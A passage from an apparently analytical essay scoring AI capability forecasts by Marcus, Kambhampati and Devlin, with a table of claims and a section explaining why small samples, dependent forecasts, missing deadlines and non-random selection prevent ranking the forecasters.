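| No system will do more than four tasks | Let several systems share the tasks | Probably correct |
| | Accept one success in many attempts | Uncertain |
| Models are highly unlikely to produce original mathematics | Allow no human guidance | Refuted, but without the Riemann proof as evidence |
| | Require a new theory | Still standing |
| | Require success on 95% of open problems | Still standing |

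### Why the scorecard doesn't rank anyone

Four claims are too few to conclude from the points that Marcus is a better forecaster than Kambhampati or Devlin. By the arithmetic used earlier for runs of successes, two correct forecasts out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, and one wrong forecast out of one is compatible with a rate as high as 95%.

Marcus's two forecasts aren't independent either. They come from the same post, and if agents had become reliable in 2025, a system would also have been more likely to do five of the tasks.

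Marcus's forecasts covered one year, so he could earn points when it ended, but Kambhampati and Devlin set no deadline and so had no date on which to earn any. They also wrote at least nine months before Marcus, when models were much weaker and the future was harder to predict.

This section uses these claims because they are well documented and raise different problems for a scorer. They are not a random sample, and a different selection could have made any of the three look better or worse. A fair comparison would have outside judges score every checkable forecast that the three and some optimists made over the same period.
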